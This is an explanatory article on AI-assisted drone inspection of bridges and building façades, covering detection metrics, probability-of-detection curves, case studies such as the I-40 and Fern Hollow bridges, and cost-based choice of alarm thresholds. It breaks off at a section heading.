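# Abstention and Calibration in AI Visual Inspection of Safety-Critical Structures

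## How cameras and software inspect a structure

Engineers judge the condition of bridges, buildings and other large structures mainly by visual inspection. A trained person looks at the surfaces, photographs and measures apparent damage, and writes a report that the owner uses to plan repairs or, rarely, to close the structure. *Drone-based bridge inspections*, a review of 131 papers by Panigati, Zini and colleagues, lists the weaknesses of this method: inspectors cannot reach every part, their judgements vary with experience, and the work on large bridges is dangerous.

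Drones with cameras solve much of the problem of reaching a structure, but a single flight can return more than a thousand photographs that must be searched for damage. Software now does part of this search by marking places that may show damage. No one reviews the unmarked places unless a person decides to look. Whether an engineer can rely on the software depends on how much real damage it misses, how closely its confidence matches its accuracy, and whether the doubtful photographs reach a person.

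### Damage that shows on a surface

The common defects in concrete are often stages of one process. *Quantum sensors could spot hidden damage in the thousands of US bridges* (Krasnok, 2026) describes how water, oxygen and salt reach the steel bars inside the concrete and make them rust. The rust expands and pushes the concrete outward. A layer then separates from the material beneath it (delamination), pieces break away (spalling), and eventually the bars are exposed. Cracks let the water in and are the hardest stage to photograph. In *Wie eine Mini-Drohne Risse im Beton aufspürt* (Römer, 2026), Patrick Herbers of Ruhr University Bochum says that concrete cracks become critical from 0.2 to 0.3 mm and are barely visible to the naked eye from two metres.

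When heavy vehicles repeatedly load and unload a steel bridge, small fatigue cracks grow near welds and bolted connections. Whether such a crack threatens the whole bridge depends on the member it is in. eCFR's *§ 650.305 Definitions*, part of the online US Code of Federal Regulations, defines a "nonredundant steel tension member" as a main steel part under tension with nothing to take over its load, whose failure may bring down part or all of the bridge. Of all visible defects, a fatigue crack in such a member can lead most directly to a collapse. Corrosion can also cause a collapse, but more slowly, by thinning the steel. A hairline crack in concrete is usually an early warning.

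On buildings, the more common danger is falling material. *无人机悬停在楼体外立面前一寸一寸扫描 杭州小区外墙巡检进入科技时代* (林, 毛 and 袁, 2026), a newspaper report from Hangzhou, describes how summer rain, typhoons and cold spells loosen plaster and tiles from walls. Singapore's Building and Construction Authority (BCA) was receiving nearly 30 reports of falling façade material a year when it announced, in *Improving facade safety through Periodic Facade Inspection (PFI) Regime* (2020), that older buildings must be inspected every seven years.

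A search for cracks and rust would miss some causes of collapse, such as a river washing soil from under a foundation. It could also miss parts that are too small. The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, killing 13 people. Its gusset plates, which join its beams, were too small, and Krasnok names this as one cause, along with added weight and construction loads.

### From a distance and at arm's length

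The observer's distance from the structure determines which of these defects an inspection can find. The eCFR defines a routine inspection as a scheduled, comprehensive inspection that establishes a bridge's condition and any change since the last record. The definition sets no distance, and inspectors do much of the work from the deck or the ground. Nonredundant steel tension members require a hands-on inspection, which takes place within arm's length of the member. At that range, an inspector can also tap concrete to hear whether it is hollow, or scrape off rust to see how much metal remains. The regulations also define an in-depth inspection, which is done close up to find deficiencies that routine procedures do not readily detect.

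Singapore's façade rules similarly distinguish visual inspections from close-range ones. Under BCA's *Circular on use of accredited drone service providers for periodic façade inspections*, a visual inspection takes place from the ground or another suitable vantage point and includes photographs of the entire façade.

A drone can take close-up photographs of a girder that nobody could reach without a crane, but it cannot tap or scrape the steel. The New York State Thruway Authority's *SMART Grant Stage 1 Final Implementation Report* (2026) describes a sensible division of labour. In October 2024 the authority's drone team surveyed the undersides of two steel truss bridges and located the rivets that needed repair before the under-bridge access vehicle arrived, which shortened the vehicle's time on site.

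### Use in 2026

Drones are now ordinary equipment for inspecting structures, but the software that searches their images is less settled. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) fact sheet *UAS 2.0* reports that transportation agencies in all 50 US states use drones. The New York State Thruway Authority, however, uses them only to supplement its mandated inspections and notes that federal rules currently limit full automation. Transport for New South Wales has evaluated drones over several years, and *Bridge Inspection Efficacy Through Integrated UAV (Drone) Technology and Intelligent Data Systems* (2025) covers AI defect detection among other subjects. A team in Bochum has built a crack-finding drone small enough for the hollow box girders inside bridges. In November, idw's *Autonome Drohne spürt Risse in Beton-Brücken auf* (2026) reported that the drone was still flying in the laboratory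 and that people would make the final assessment. Façade inspection is further along. BCA's *Enhancing safety across the built environment* reports that by about March 2023, drones had flown at more than 75% of the buildings in Singapore's inspection scheme, and 11 of the 20 or more drone providers had developed AI defect detection. 林 and colleagues report that a property manager in Hangzhou is flying ordinary and thermal cameras past 132 buildings and recording the suspect spots on each. For construction sites, FHWA offers technical briefs on drone inspection, and AsiaOne's *Built environment sector to get 'Iron Man' upgrade with robot leasing scheme* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Singapore announced "virtual inspection" across its government agencies.

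### One photograph, from flight to report

Bartczak, Bassier and Vergauwen (2025), in *Evaluation of a UAS-based Bridge Inspection Framework with Automated Damage Candidate Suggestion*, carried out every step on a real bridge, the Merendreebrug near Ghent in Belgium, a three-span concrete road bridge about 130 m long. Their drone made seven passes beneath the deck at about 1 m/s, about 5 m from the structure, and took a picture every 0.7 seconds. Nineteen minutes of flying produced 1,282 photographs. Satellite positioning dropped out under the concrete, and at worst the drone strayed more than 2 m from its planned line. It also had to keep clear of the piers, which left a gap in coverage between the cross-bracings where no later step could detect damage.

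The detail visible in these photographs depends first on how much surface each pixel covers. If a picture 5,000 pixels wide spans 5 m of concrete, each pixel covers 1 mm. A crack 0.3 mm wide then fills less than a third of a pixel, so at best it appears as a faint darkening. Flying closer reduces the area each pixel covers, but it requires more photographs and raises the risk of collision. Radiance's *What Does It Take to Make Drone Inspection Autonomous?* (2026), from an EU research project on buildings, lists distance and resolution among the things to decide before take-off. Bartczak and colleagues avoided the problem by searching for exposed reinforcing bars, which are easier to find than fine cracks.

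The photograph then goes to a neural network, a program whose weights come from training on labelled examples. These networks usually take small pictures of a fixed size. Shrinking a large photograph to fit removes thin details, so many systems cut it into patches and process each at full resolution. But a patch leaves out its surroundings, and patches do not always give better results. On 18 test photographs from the Ghent flight, the network found 42% of the labelled damage using whole pictures resized to 3,000 pixels, and 38% using patches of 1,000 by 480 pixels.

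Networks for this work produce one of three kinds of result:

- Classification gives a whole patch one label, such as "crack" or "no crack". It needs relatively little computing, which matters on a drone, the setting of *Robust Lightweight Crack Classification for Real-Time UAV Bridge Inspection* (2026). The label does not show where in the patch the crack runs.
- Detection draws a box round each suspected defect and names its type. The Ghent team used a detector from the YOLO family ("You Only Look Once"). Holm, McElroy and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Barrier to AI-Driven Inspection*, explain the name: older two-stage detectors first propose regions and then classify them, while YOLO predicts all the boxes and their types in a single pass.
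- Segmentation labels each pixel as defect or background, so an engineer can measure the length of a crack or the area of a spall. *SAM3-LoRA* (2026) adapts a general image model to segment several kinds of structural defect.

The software gives each label, box or pixel a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of a defect, and flags whatever scores above a set threshold. Bartczak and colleagues chose a very low threshold of 0.1 because they wanted to miss as little as possible, and they accepted many false alarms in return. The software drew 16,822 boxes on the 1,282 photographs, about 13 per photograph. It often flagged concrete joints, dirt and spider webs as exposed bars.

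The software projected each box onto a 3D model of the bridge. The team excluded about 6,000 boxes that landed on the road surface, the ground, fixtures such as streetlights, or nothing. Because overlapping photographs show the same spot more than once, the software merged boxes whose centres lay within 0.3 m of each other, which left 1,813 candidates. Human review took about four hours, or roughly eight seconds per candidate, and kept 66. Sorting these by type took another 15 minutes and gave 24 exposed bars, 16 corrosion spots, 9 likely delaminations, 8 spalls, 5 cracks and 4 drainage faults.

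The engineer's report starts from such a list of defects. The engineer still has to work out what caused each defect, how serious it is and what to do about it. To do that, the engineer needs the design, the inspection history and the traffic loads as well as the photographs.

### Hits, misses and false calls

The software can be right about a patch in two ways and wrong in two ways. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 patches, 20 of which contain a defect.

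| | Defect present | No defect |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 hits | 48 false calls |
| Not flagged | 4 misses | 932 correct clearances |

Recall is the share of real defects that the software flags:

recall = hits / (hits + misses) = 16 / 20 = 0.80

Precision is the share of flags that are right:

precision = hits / (hits + false calls) = 16 / 64 = 0.25

The software's accuracy, the share of all patches it classifies correctly, is 94.8%. This figure is nearly useless because software that never flagged anything would reach 98%.

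Holm and colleagues apply these formulas to pixels. Their own test uses microscope images of 3D-printed tungsten, not structures. A pixel recall of 0.80 may mean that the software found every crack and traced four-fifths of each, or that it traced most cracks perfectly and missed the others entirely. Those results are very different for safety. Recall also combines large and small defects in one figure, while a probability of detection curve plots the chance of finding a defect against its size.

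By these measures the Ghent results were poor. If the human review was correct, 66 of the 1,813 candidates were real findings, a precision of about 0.04. Recall on the 18 labelled photographs was 0.42 at best, so the system missed more than half of the labelled damage. Even that figure is slightly inflated, because the team chose its settings on the same 18 photographs. But a bar missed in one photograph may be detected in another, so the share missed on the whole bridge could be smaller. A comparison with the latest conventional inspection report would have helped to determine that share, but Bartczak and colleagues had not yet made one.

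### Report, clear or refer

Software with a single threshold either reports a region as a defect or clears it without alerting anyone. In Ghent, reviewers worked through the software's list of candidates, so damage that was not on the list could pass without anyone looking for it. The review screen had no way to add a defect that the software had missed.

The third output is referral, in which the software abstains and sends the location to a person. A simple version uses two thresholds. It might report everything scoring above 0.7, clear everything below 0.05, and refer the rest. A blurred or badly lit photograph is a reason to refer the location whatever its score. The human review in Ghent marked two drainage faults "uncertain" for further investigation, but the detector had no such option. Sometimes a second photograph may be enough, without referral to a person. Radiance describes a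 drone that would leave its route for a closer view of a possible crack and then resume. In Singapore, software cannot clear a location on its own, because BCA's *Periodic Facade Inspection (PFI)* requires the responsible professional to review all the photographs personally.

Calibration and abstention are easy to confuse when software uses scores to choose which cases to refer. Scores are calibrated if they match how often defects occur, so that about 20% of the regions scored 0.2 contain one. Abstention means declining to decide a case. A model with perfectly calibrated scores may still decide every image. Bad calibration also doesn't prevent a model from referring exactly those images it would have got wrong.

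## Missed defects and the probability of detection

The detector in Ghent found at most 42% of the labelled damage, but that figure covers only damage that somebody could see in the photographs. An inspection can also lose a defect before the software runs or after it has finished. For a defect that shows on the surface, there are five ways to lose it:

1. No photograph shows it.
2. A photograph shows it, but at too few pixels.
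3. The software does not flag it.
4. The software flags it and a reviewer dismisses the flag.
5. The report records it and the owner does nothing.

Each step acts only on the defects that the previous step passed on, so the shares multiply. Suppose, with invented figures, that the photographs cover 95% of a bridge's defects, 90% of those span enough pixels to be detected, the software flags 80% of those, reviewers keep 95% of the correct flags, and the owner repairs 90% of what the report lists. The owner then repairs 58% of the defects (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.58), although the software has a recall of 80%. Raising the recall to 95% would increase the share repaired to only 69%.

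### How much surface a pixel covers

When the camera faces the surface squarely, the area one pixel covers depends on the pixel pitch (the spacing of the light-sensitive cells on the sensor), the distance to the surface, and the focal length of the lens.

surface per pixel = pixel pitch × distance / focal length

At 5 m from the concrete, each pixel of a camera with a 3.3 µm pixel pitch and a 35 mm lens covers a width of 0.0033 mm × 5,000 mm / 35 mm = 0.47 mm. The table compares that with a crack 0.2 mm wide, about the width at which cracks in concrete start to matter.

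| Distance | Surface per pixel | Width of a 0.2 mm crack | Photographs needed, relative to 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.47 mm | 0.4 pixels | 1 |
| 2 m | 0.19 mm | 1.1 pixels | 6 |
| 1 m | 0.09 mm | 2.1 pixels | 25 |

Real photographs are usually worse than this. When a camera views the surface at 60° from square-on, each pixel covers twice the length in one direction. Movement also blurs the picture. A drone flying at 1 m/s, the speed in Ghent, travels 2 mm during an exposure of 1/500 of a second, which is more than four pixels at a distance of 5 m. Keeping the blur to one pixel would take an exposure of about 1/2,000 of a second, which is difficult in the low light under a bridge deck.

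Whether a crack narrower than a pixel is visible depends on how much it darkens the pixels it crosses. If clean concrete has a brightness of 150 and the inside of a crack 50, a pixel that is 42% crack has a brightness of 108. A line of such pixels stands out on smooth concrete. At 1.67 mm per pixel, the same crack fills 12% of a pixel and lowers its brightness to 138, a drop that stains and surface grain can easily hide.

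Oguntoye, Sourav and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating the Use of Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, measured how image resolution affects crack visibility on a new bridge deck in Des Moines, Iowa. They marked 39 cracks between 0.2 and 0.55 mm wide, flew a drone over them, and asked four people who had never seen the deck to look for the cracks in the stitched images. At 0.66 to 0.88 mm per pixel, 36 of the 39 cracks were visible. At 1.67 mm per pixel, only 4 of 31 were. These figures overstate what a real search would find, because spray paint and chalk showed the reviewers where to look. They also apply to human reviewers, not software.

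The surface also mattered. On a second deck, with grooved concrete, the team measured nine cracks that were wider on average. At 0.85 mm per pixel, the reviewers' combined scores put only five in a visible category (the text gives six), and at 2.02 mm per pixel none was visible. Finer detail also took longer to capture. Low flights over the Des Moines deck had to be manual and took 225 minutes, compared with an estimated 25 minutes for an automatic flight at about 15 m.

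Fatigue cracks in steel are harder to photograph. In *Fatigue Crack Detection Using Unmanned Aerial Systems in Under-Bridge Inspection*, Dorafshan, Maguire and colleagues (2017) found in indoor tests that their best drone had to come within about 25 cm of a test crack to show it. In March 2017 they then flew it under a steel bridge near Ashton, Idaho, where inspectors had already found fatigue cracks and marked them in black pen. Gusts kept the drone about 75 cm from the steel for most of the flight, and it never came closer than about 50 cm. Its downward-facing sonar followed the river's current, so the team did not fly over water and reached only four of the 15 floor beams.

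The photographs showed the inspectors' marker lines but not the cracks. At one end of the fourth beam, the pen ran over the crack itself, so it is impossible to tell from that photograph whether the crack would have been visible without the ink. The team's edge-detection software traced the marker lines, and a crack detector trained on inspectors' photographs could also learn to pick up the ink instead of the cracks. Spider webs and dirt covered some of the other welds. A newer drone might hold its position better in the wind, but it would still have to get close enough, and spider webs would still block its camera's view.

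### The I-40 and Fern Hollow bridges

The Hernando de Soto Bridge carries Interstate 40 across the Mississippi at Memphis. Its main spans hang from steel arches, and hollow steel boxes called tie girders hold the ends of each arch together. If a tie girder breaks, engineers expect the span to fall. On 11 May 2021, inspectors checking the bridge's cables noticed that one of these girders had broken more than halfway through. The authorities closed the bridge within hours and kept it closed for almost three months.

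Santosuosso, McGormley and colleagues (2021), in *I-40 Hernando deSoto Bridge Fracture Investigation*, traced the break to two cracks, 17 and 20 cm long, that formed in a weld when the fabricator repaired it around 1970. For years both cracks lay inside the box, where no outside camera could have seen them. The five ways therefore apply only once a defect has reached a visible surface.

In 1982 a contractor tested the weld with ultrasound and missed both cracks. A Tennessee official told UALR Public Radio, in *How authorities missed the flaw that nearly brought down the I-40 bridge* (2022), that the testers had probably scanned too narrow a strip, because the repair had left the weld unusually wide. If so, the scan never covered the cracks, just as a visual inspection can fail to photograph a defect. The test did detect a smaller flaw nearby, which the record classified as slag, a by-product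 of welding, within the acceptable limits. When Santosuosso and colleagues cut the steel open four decades later, they found that this flaw was a shallow crack, though not one of the two that broke the girder.

By 2016 the fracture had probably reached the outside of the girder. A photograph a kayaker took that year from the river, 120 feet below, appears to show it. Arkansas was supposed to inspect the girder from within arm's length every year. The state's review, summarised in Equipment World's *Inspection Failure*, found that one inspector missed the crack in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2020, and another in 2018. The first inspector said it was unsafe to move the inspection vehicle's arm along the outside of the girder. According to ENR's *Arkansas DOT Rejects Terminated Employee Safety Concerns Over Incomplete Bridge Inspection*, his manager rejected this claim and wrote that a proper inspection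 would have found the crack.

A drone had also filmed the crack in May 2019. The Arkansas Department of Transportation explained in *ARDOT Confirms Failure in Inspection Process and Vows to Increase Redundancies* (2021) that a contractor shot the video while inspecting the cables and the upper part of the bridge, not the steel below. The crack was large enough for people to recognise in the video two years later, but nobody had the job of looking at that girder. This failure differs from a search that finds nothing, and the third item in the list has to cover both.

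This is also the failure that software can best prevent, because a detector can search every frame, whatever the purpose of the flight. Even so, a detector might have missed this crack, or no one might have read the flag in time.

On 28 January 2022, the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh collapsed with a bus and several cars on it, falling about 100 feet into a park, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in *Collapse of the Fern Hollow Bridge*. A steel plate tying one of the bridge's legs had corroded until it failed. The NTSB blamed the city for not acting on repeated recommendations in its inspection reports. In some places the steel had visible holes, and an NTSB engineer quoted by Carrier Management (2024) said that inspectors had been making similar recommendations for more than 15 years. Better detection of corrosion would have given the city little new information.

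The inspections were at fault, as well as the owner who ignored a recorded defect. Pittsburgh Union Progress, in *NTSB cites Pittsburgh, state, federal failures in Fern Hollow collapse* (2024), quotes an NTSB finding that inspectors had not correctly identified the bridge's fracture-critical members (now called nonredundant steel tension members). The calculation of the bridge's load capacity was also wrong. An owner has less reason to repair a corroded plate quickly if the report does not explain that the whole bridge depends on it, and software that outlines rust in a photograph cannot supply that information.

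### Probability of detection curves

Aircraft and oil engineers have long judged inspection methods using probability of detection (POD) curves, which show how the chance of finding a defect changes with its size. The curves also help engineers decide how often to inspect, because an inspection has to find a growing crack before it reaches a dangerous length.

To draw one, testers need a set of defects whose sizes they know. They record each attempt to find a defect as a hit or a miss, and then fit a curve to the results. A common choice is the logistic formula, in which a is the size of the defect and ln is the natural logarithm:

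POD(a) = exp(θ₀ + θ₁ ln a) / (1 + exp(θ₀ + θ₁ ln a))

The two numbers θ₀ and θ₁ set the position and steepness of the curve. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the pair that makes the observed hits and misses most probable. Two sizes then summarise the curve:

a50 = exp(−θ₀ / θ₁)

a90 = a50 × 9^(1/θ₁)

Inspectors find half of all defects of size a50 and nine in ten of size a90. The 9 in the second formula is the odds of detection at a90, or nine hits for every miss. A small θ₁ gives a flat curve, with a90 many times larger than a50.

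Both sizes are estimates from a limited number of trials, so the true curve may lie lower. Testers therefore calculate a 95% confidence band around the curve and read the 90% size from its lower edge. This size, called a90/95, is the cautious figure to use when a miss could be dangerous. It is always larger than a90, and with scattered data it can be much larger or impossible to calculate.

The logistic formula also assumes that a large enough defect is almost certain to be found, because the curve climbs towards 100% as defect size increases, as long as θ₁ is positive. It therefore cannot account for a large crack that goes unnoticed because of its location.

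### Thirty inspectors and seventy cracks

Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019), in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, tested how well people find cracks at close range. They believed theirs was the first statistically significant study of its kind in the United States. At Purdue University they built a steel frame that held short pieces of bridge girder about 25 feet above the ground, with a wooden deck on top for shade and braces as obstructions. Thirty working inspectors from state departments, private firms and federal agencies examined 147 painted specimens from a man-lift. The specimens had 70 cracks, from half an inch to 5⅜ inches long (13 to 137 mm). An inspection took just over four hours on average.

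The inspectors found 46 of the 70 cracks on average, or 65%. The best found 60 (86%) and the worst found 22 (31%). False calls varied even more, from 14 to 268 per inspector, with an average of 90. On those averages, only about one reported crack in three was real. The false-call count slightly overstates the errors because it includes places where an inspector wrote "possible crack" and asked for a further test. Inspectors who made more false calls did not find more real cracks.

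The inspectors found 46% of cracks between half an inch and an inch long, and 91% of those over 5 inches. The fitted curve has an a50 of 1 inch (25 mm) and an a90 of 5.5 inches (140 mm). Campbell and colleagues could not give an a90/95 because the inspectors differed too much. Three of the 30 inspectors were no better at finding long cracks than short ones, which the model does not allow for. Without those three, a90 falls to 4.5 inches. The trial therefore gives no firm figure for the length of crack that a hands-on inspection will reliably catch.

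Length was only part of the explanation. At equal length, cracks at rivet holes were about 16 percentage points more likely to be found than the other two types, which ran along welds or formed where the steel had bent out of its plane. Twenty-three of the 30 inspectors found the smallest crack, which was half an inch long and at a rivet hole. Three cracks were missed by every inspector. One was 3¼ inches long and ran along the edge of a weld. The other two, ¾ inch and 1¾ inches long, were at the ends of stiffeners, the plates that stop a girder from buckling. Inspectors with more years in the job did very slightly worse.

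The test was easier than real work in some respects. The inspectors knew they were being watched, the instructions warned that any specimen might be cracked, and staff led them to each one. On a real bridge, an inspector can skip a girder, as seems to have happened at Memphis.

Two other parts of the trial went so badly that the team stopped them after 11 inspectors. Inspectors working from the ground found 4% of the cracks, though some cracks were not visible from there. On weathering steel, which forms its own protective layer of rust, they found 11%, and six of the 11 inspectors found none. The weathering steel figure is probably too low for a bridge in use, because rust slowly covered the cracks in the motionless specimens, while traffic would have kept them open.

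*Benchmarking Unmanned Aerial Systems-Assisted Inspection of Steel Bridges for Fatigue Cracks* (Dorafshan, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) compared drone inspection results with these hands-on results. Four inspectors flew a drone past full-sized specimens from the Purdue trial, and 19 inspectors later reviewed the videos at a desk. Crack detection was comparable with that of the 30 hands-on inspectors, but the hands-on inspections were more accurate.

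This result is more favorable to drones than the Idaho flight, but it is weak evidence that the two methods are equal. When individual inspectors range from 31% to 86%, four pilots are too few to establish an average. The 19 reviewers add less evidence than their number suggests, because they all worked from the same few flights and could not find a crack that the video did not show.

### A curve for crack-finding software

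Kompanets, Leonetti and colleagues (2023), in *Probability of detection curve for the automatic visual inspection of steel bridges*, made what they believed was the first attempt at a POD curve for software that finds cracks in photographs of steel bridges. Their neural network performs segmentation, marking the pixels it classifies as crack. They counted these pixels in each photograph and recorded a detection when the count passed a threshold. They tested the network on 100 photographs with cracks of known length and 300 without cracks.

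They drew two curves from the same 100 photographs. The first counts every pixel the software marks as crack towards a hit, wherever it is, while the second counts only marked pixels on the real crack. The table shows both alongside the values they used for the Purdue inspectors.

| | a50 | a90 | a90/95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue inspectors, hands-on | 25.6 mm | 138.7 mm | not available |
| Software, all marked pixels count | 33.2 mm | 182.8 mm | 427.9 mm |
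| Software, only pixels on the crack count | 78.9 mm | 427.9 mm | 1,254.5 mm |

The figure 427.9 mm appears twice, as the a90/95 of one curve and the a90 of the other. It looks plausible as an a90. Together with the a50 of 78.9 mm, it gives θ₁ = 1.30, almost the same steepness as the first curve (1.29). It also puts the two curves 23 percentage points apart at 100 mm, close to the "almost 25%" that Kompanets and colleagues describe. The a90/95 can't be checked in a similar way because the paper does not print the individual results behind the confidence band. A copying error is more likely than two different quantities agreeing to four digits by chance. The 427.9 mm in the last column is best left unused until someone recalculates it.

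Kompanets and colleagues concluded that the software performs about as well as ordinary visual inspection. That conclusion depends on the first curve, which can count a photograph as a detection even if the software overlooked the crack and marked a shadow instead. That counting is fair if a person will then search the whole photograph. If the person looks only at the marked spot, the second curve applies, and the crack length found half the time rises from 33 to 79 mm.

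The false calls make the first curve look even weaker. The software's reported false positive rate was 69%, down from roughly 100% before the team retrained it on its own mistakes. The 69% is an upper confidence limit, so the software probably flagged around 65% of the crack-free photographs in the test. On the first curve, a photograph with a 50 mm crack has a 63% chance of being flagged, about the same as a photograph with no crack, so a flag was almost no evidence of a short crack.

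One reason is that the photographs with cracks mostly showed welded joints, while those without showed other parts of bridges, with more gaps and shadows that look like cracks. A fairer set might give a lower false positive rate. It might also give a lower first curve, since fewer accidental marks would count as hits.

The choice of photographs affects the curves in three more ways:

- Some of the 100 crack photographs had also been used to train the network, which makes its results look better than they would on new pictures.
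- Some showed no visible crack at all, only an inspector's marks saying that one was there. These make the results look worse, though perhaps realistically so.
- Inspectors had taken all of the photographs by hand during normal inspections, and the crack lengths came from what they had written on the steel. A crack that the inspectors had missed could not enter the test.

The last of these matters most for safety. The curves describe how often software finds cracks that people have already found, so they can't show whether it would find cracks that people missed. The Purdue specimens do not have this problem, because the researchers made the cracks themselves and knew about the three that every inspector missed.

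The measurements from 2025 cover other parts of the problem. The Ghent team used real drone photographs but did not break its recall down by size. Oguntoye and colleagues measured how visibility changes with resolution, but used human reviewers. Kompanets and colleagues suggested joining the two kinds of evidence by plotting the probability of detection against crack length in pixels. An engineer could then use the pixel formula to work out how close a particular camera must fly. With the camera described above, a crack 50 mm long covers about 106 pixels at 5 m and about 530 at 1 m. For cracks in concrete, width in pixels would probably matter more than length.

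### Whether repeated inspections make up for misses

People often defend an imperfect inspection method by arguing that it will be repeated. A crack missed at one inspection can be found at the next, and the chance of missing it every time shrinks quickly. If each inspection has a 65% chance of finding a crack, the chance of missing it five times in a row is 0.35⁵, or about 0.5%.

This calculation is valid only if misses are independent, meaning that a miss this year does not make a miss next year more likely. The Purdue trial amounts to 30 inspections of the same 70 cracks, and its misses were clearly not independent. All 30 inspectors missed a ¾-inch crack, a 3¼-inch crack and one other. On a logistic curve with the trial's a50 and a90, an inspector has about a 41% chance of finding a ¾-inch crack, so the chance that 30 independent inspectors would all miss it is less than one in a million.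 The chance is far smaller for the 3¼-inch crack, which each inspector has about an 82% chance of finding. Something about the cracks' location or appearance hid them from every inspector.

A few such cracks can make the calculated miss rate much too low. Suppose that inspectors can never find those three and have an equal chance, about 69%, of finding each of the other 67. After five inspections, about 4.6% of the cracks would still be undetected, nine times the 0.5% calculated by assuming independence. The three cracks make up almost all of that share, so more inspections of the same kind would hardly reduce it. Thirty misses do not prove that a crack is impossible to find. The true chance of detecting it could be as high as 10% per inspection, but even then five inspections would all miss it about 59% of the time.

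A better argument for repeating inspections is that cracks grow. A crack too short to notice this year may be obvious in three years, and regular inspections rely on this. This works when growth is slow and steady, but Santosuosso and colleagues found no sign of gradual fatigue growth in the Memphis girder. The two original cracks stayed the same for years, and then the steel broke in three sudden stages. The second stage probably made the fracture visible from outside, and it stayed visible through at least two more annual inspections, probably five.

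Those inspections were far from independent. The state had a procedure for rotating its teams and nominally followed it, but the review quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette found that the named leader changed from year to year while the same man kept inspecting the same arch spans. The inspector who took over in 2018 had never inspected that part of the bridge before, and he missed the crack too.

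The same network with the same settings will normally miss the same crack in the same photograph every time it runs. A new flight brings different light and a different angle, which may reveal a crack that was in shadow. It will not help the network detect a kind of crack it has never learned to recognise, or any crack in a girder that the flight plan leaves out.

A second inspection helps more when it can fail for different reasons from the first. After the Memphis closure, the US highway authorities told states to test similar welds with ultrasound, which can find a crack before it reaches the surface. Santosuosso and colleagues recommended ultrasonic testing about every ten years, alongside regular inspections from within arm's reach. Using both methods is still no guarantee, since ultrasound had missed the same two cracks at Memphis in 1982. How much a second method adds can only be measured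 by counting the defects that both methods miss on a structure where the location of every defect is already known.

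## Setting the alarm threshold when defects are rare and misses are costly

A probability of detection curve for software applies to only one threshold. At a lower threshold, the software flags more cracks of every length, along with more shadows, joints and stains. In *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026) chose a threshold of 0.01, at which their software missed 10% of the cracks and raised false alarms in 20% of the images. Whether that threshold is suitable depends on how rare cracks are and how serious the consequences of each kind of error are.

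### Why most flags are false

Suppose a drone returns 10,000 images of a bridge, and 20 of them show a crack. The software flags 95% of the cracked images and 5% of the clean ones.

hits = 0.95 × 20 = 19

false calls = 0.05 × 9,980 = 499

precision = 19 / (19 + 499) = 3.7%

A reviewer would see about 26 false flags for every real one, even though the software is not especially bad, because the 5% of clean images it wrongly flags far outnumber the cracks. The table shows how the same hypothetical software might perform at other thresholds.

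| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False calls | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 12 | 8 | 10 | 55% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 3 | 100 | 15% | 99.0% |
| 0.2 | 19 | 1 | 499 | 3.7% | 95.0% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0 | 2,000 | 1.0% | 80.0% |

Accuracy is highest at 0.9, where the software misses eight of the 20 cracks. *Smart Surveillance of Structural Health* (2025), a review of 77 studies of concrete bridges, warns that accuracy can mislead in this way when one class dominates the data. The imbalance is also large among pixels. *Inspect Any Crack* (Rostami, Chen and Hosseini, 2026) reports that cracks fill an average of 1.9% of each image in OmniCrack30k, which pools more than 20 crack datasets.

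A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold and leaves out the correct clearances that inflate accuracy. It lets an engineer see how many more false calls come with each additional crack found. In the example, finding 19 cracks instead of 17 adds about 400 false calls, and finding the last crack adds another 1,500.

Precision figures from a test set rarely apply to a real bridge, because test sets contain a far higher proportion of defects. In *Robust Lightweight Crack Classification for Real-Time UAV Bridge Inspection*, the basic network had 83% precision on images of bridge decks, about 15% of which were cracked. It found 64% of the cracked images and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the others. If only 20 in 10,000 images were cracked and those two rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 5%.

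Researchers often summarize the precision-recall curve by the area under it, called average precision. *Saliency-Guided Deep Learning for Bridge Defect Detection in Drone Imagery* (Hebbache, Allili and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean average precision of 0.99 across five kinds of defect. But an inspection team has to run the software at one threshold, and the paper gives no miss rate or false-call rate for any threshold. The dataset also has about as many examples of cracks as of plain background, which makes precision higher than it would be where defects are rare.

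### A threshold from two costs

If a team can say how bad each error is, it can calculate the threshold. Let p be the probability that an image contains a defect, C_miss the cost of clearing a defective image, and C_false the cost of flagging a clean one. Clearing the image has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. Flagging is cheaper when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

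which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a more general version in which correct decisions can have costs too. Suppose a false call costs 5, for a reviewer's short look, and a miss costs 50,000. The threshold is then 5 / 50,005, or about 0.0001, so the software should flag an image even when it is 99.98% likely to be clean.

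Of the 10,000 images, 0.2% show a crack, which is 20 times the threshold. So under the rule, without any software, a person should look at every image. The software is useful only if it can pick out images that are at least 20 times less likely than average to show a crack.

Total costs show the same thing. At a threshold of 0.2, one miss and 499 false calls cost 52,495. Having a person check every image costs 49,900 for 9,980 unnecessary looks. With these costs, software with 95% recall is therefore slightly worse than checking every image by hand, assuming the person misses nothing. At a threshold of 0.05, the software finds all 20 cracks and the cost drops to 10,000. The calculation also uses the same cost for every false call, which is wrong if reviewers start dismissing flags after hundreds of false ones.

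The rule compares p with 0.0001, so a score of 0.0001 has to mean that about one in 10,000 images with that score contains a defect. This is hard to check because a team would need about 30,000 labelled images with scores at that level, and no crack in any of them, to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.0001. OmniCrack30k contains about that many images in total.

An easier way to use the same costs is to find the threshold by experiment, which Elkan recommends for models that rank cases well but give wrong probabilities. The team runs the software on labelled images, adds up the costs at each threshold and picks the one with the lowest total. The scores then only have to rank cracked images above clean ones. But with only 20 cracks in the labelled set, the choice depends almost entirely on the one or two cracks with the lowest scores, and another 20 cracks could give a very different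 threshold.

### When a miss can kill

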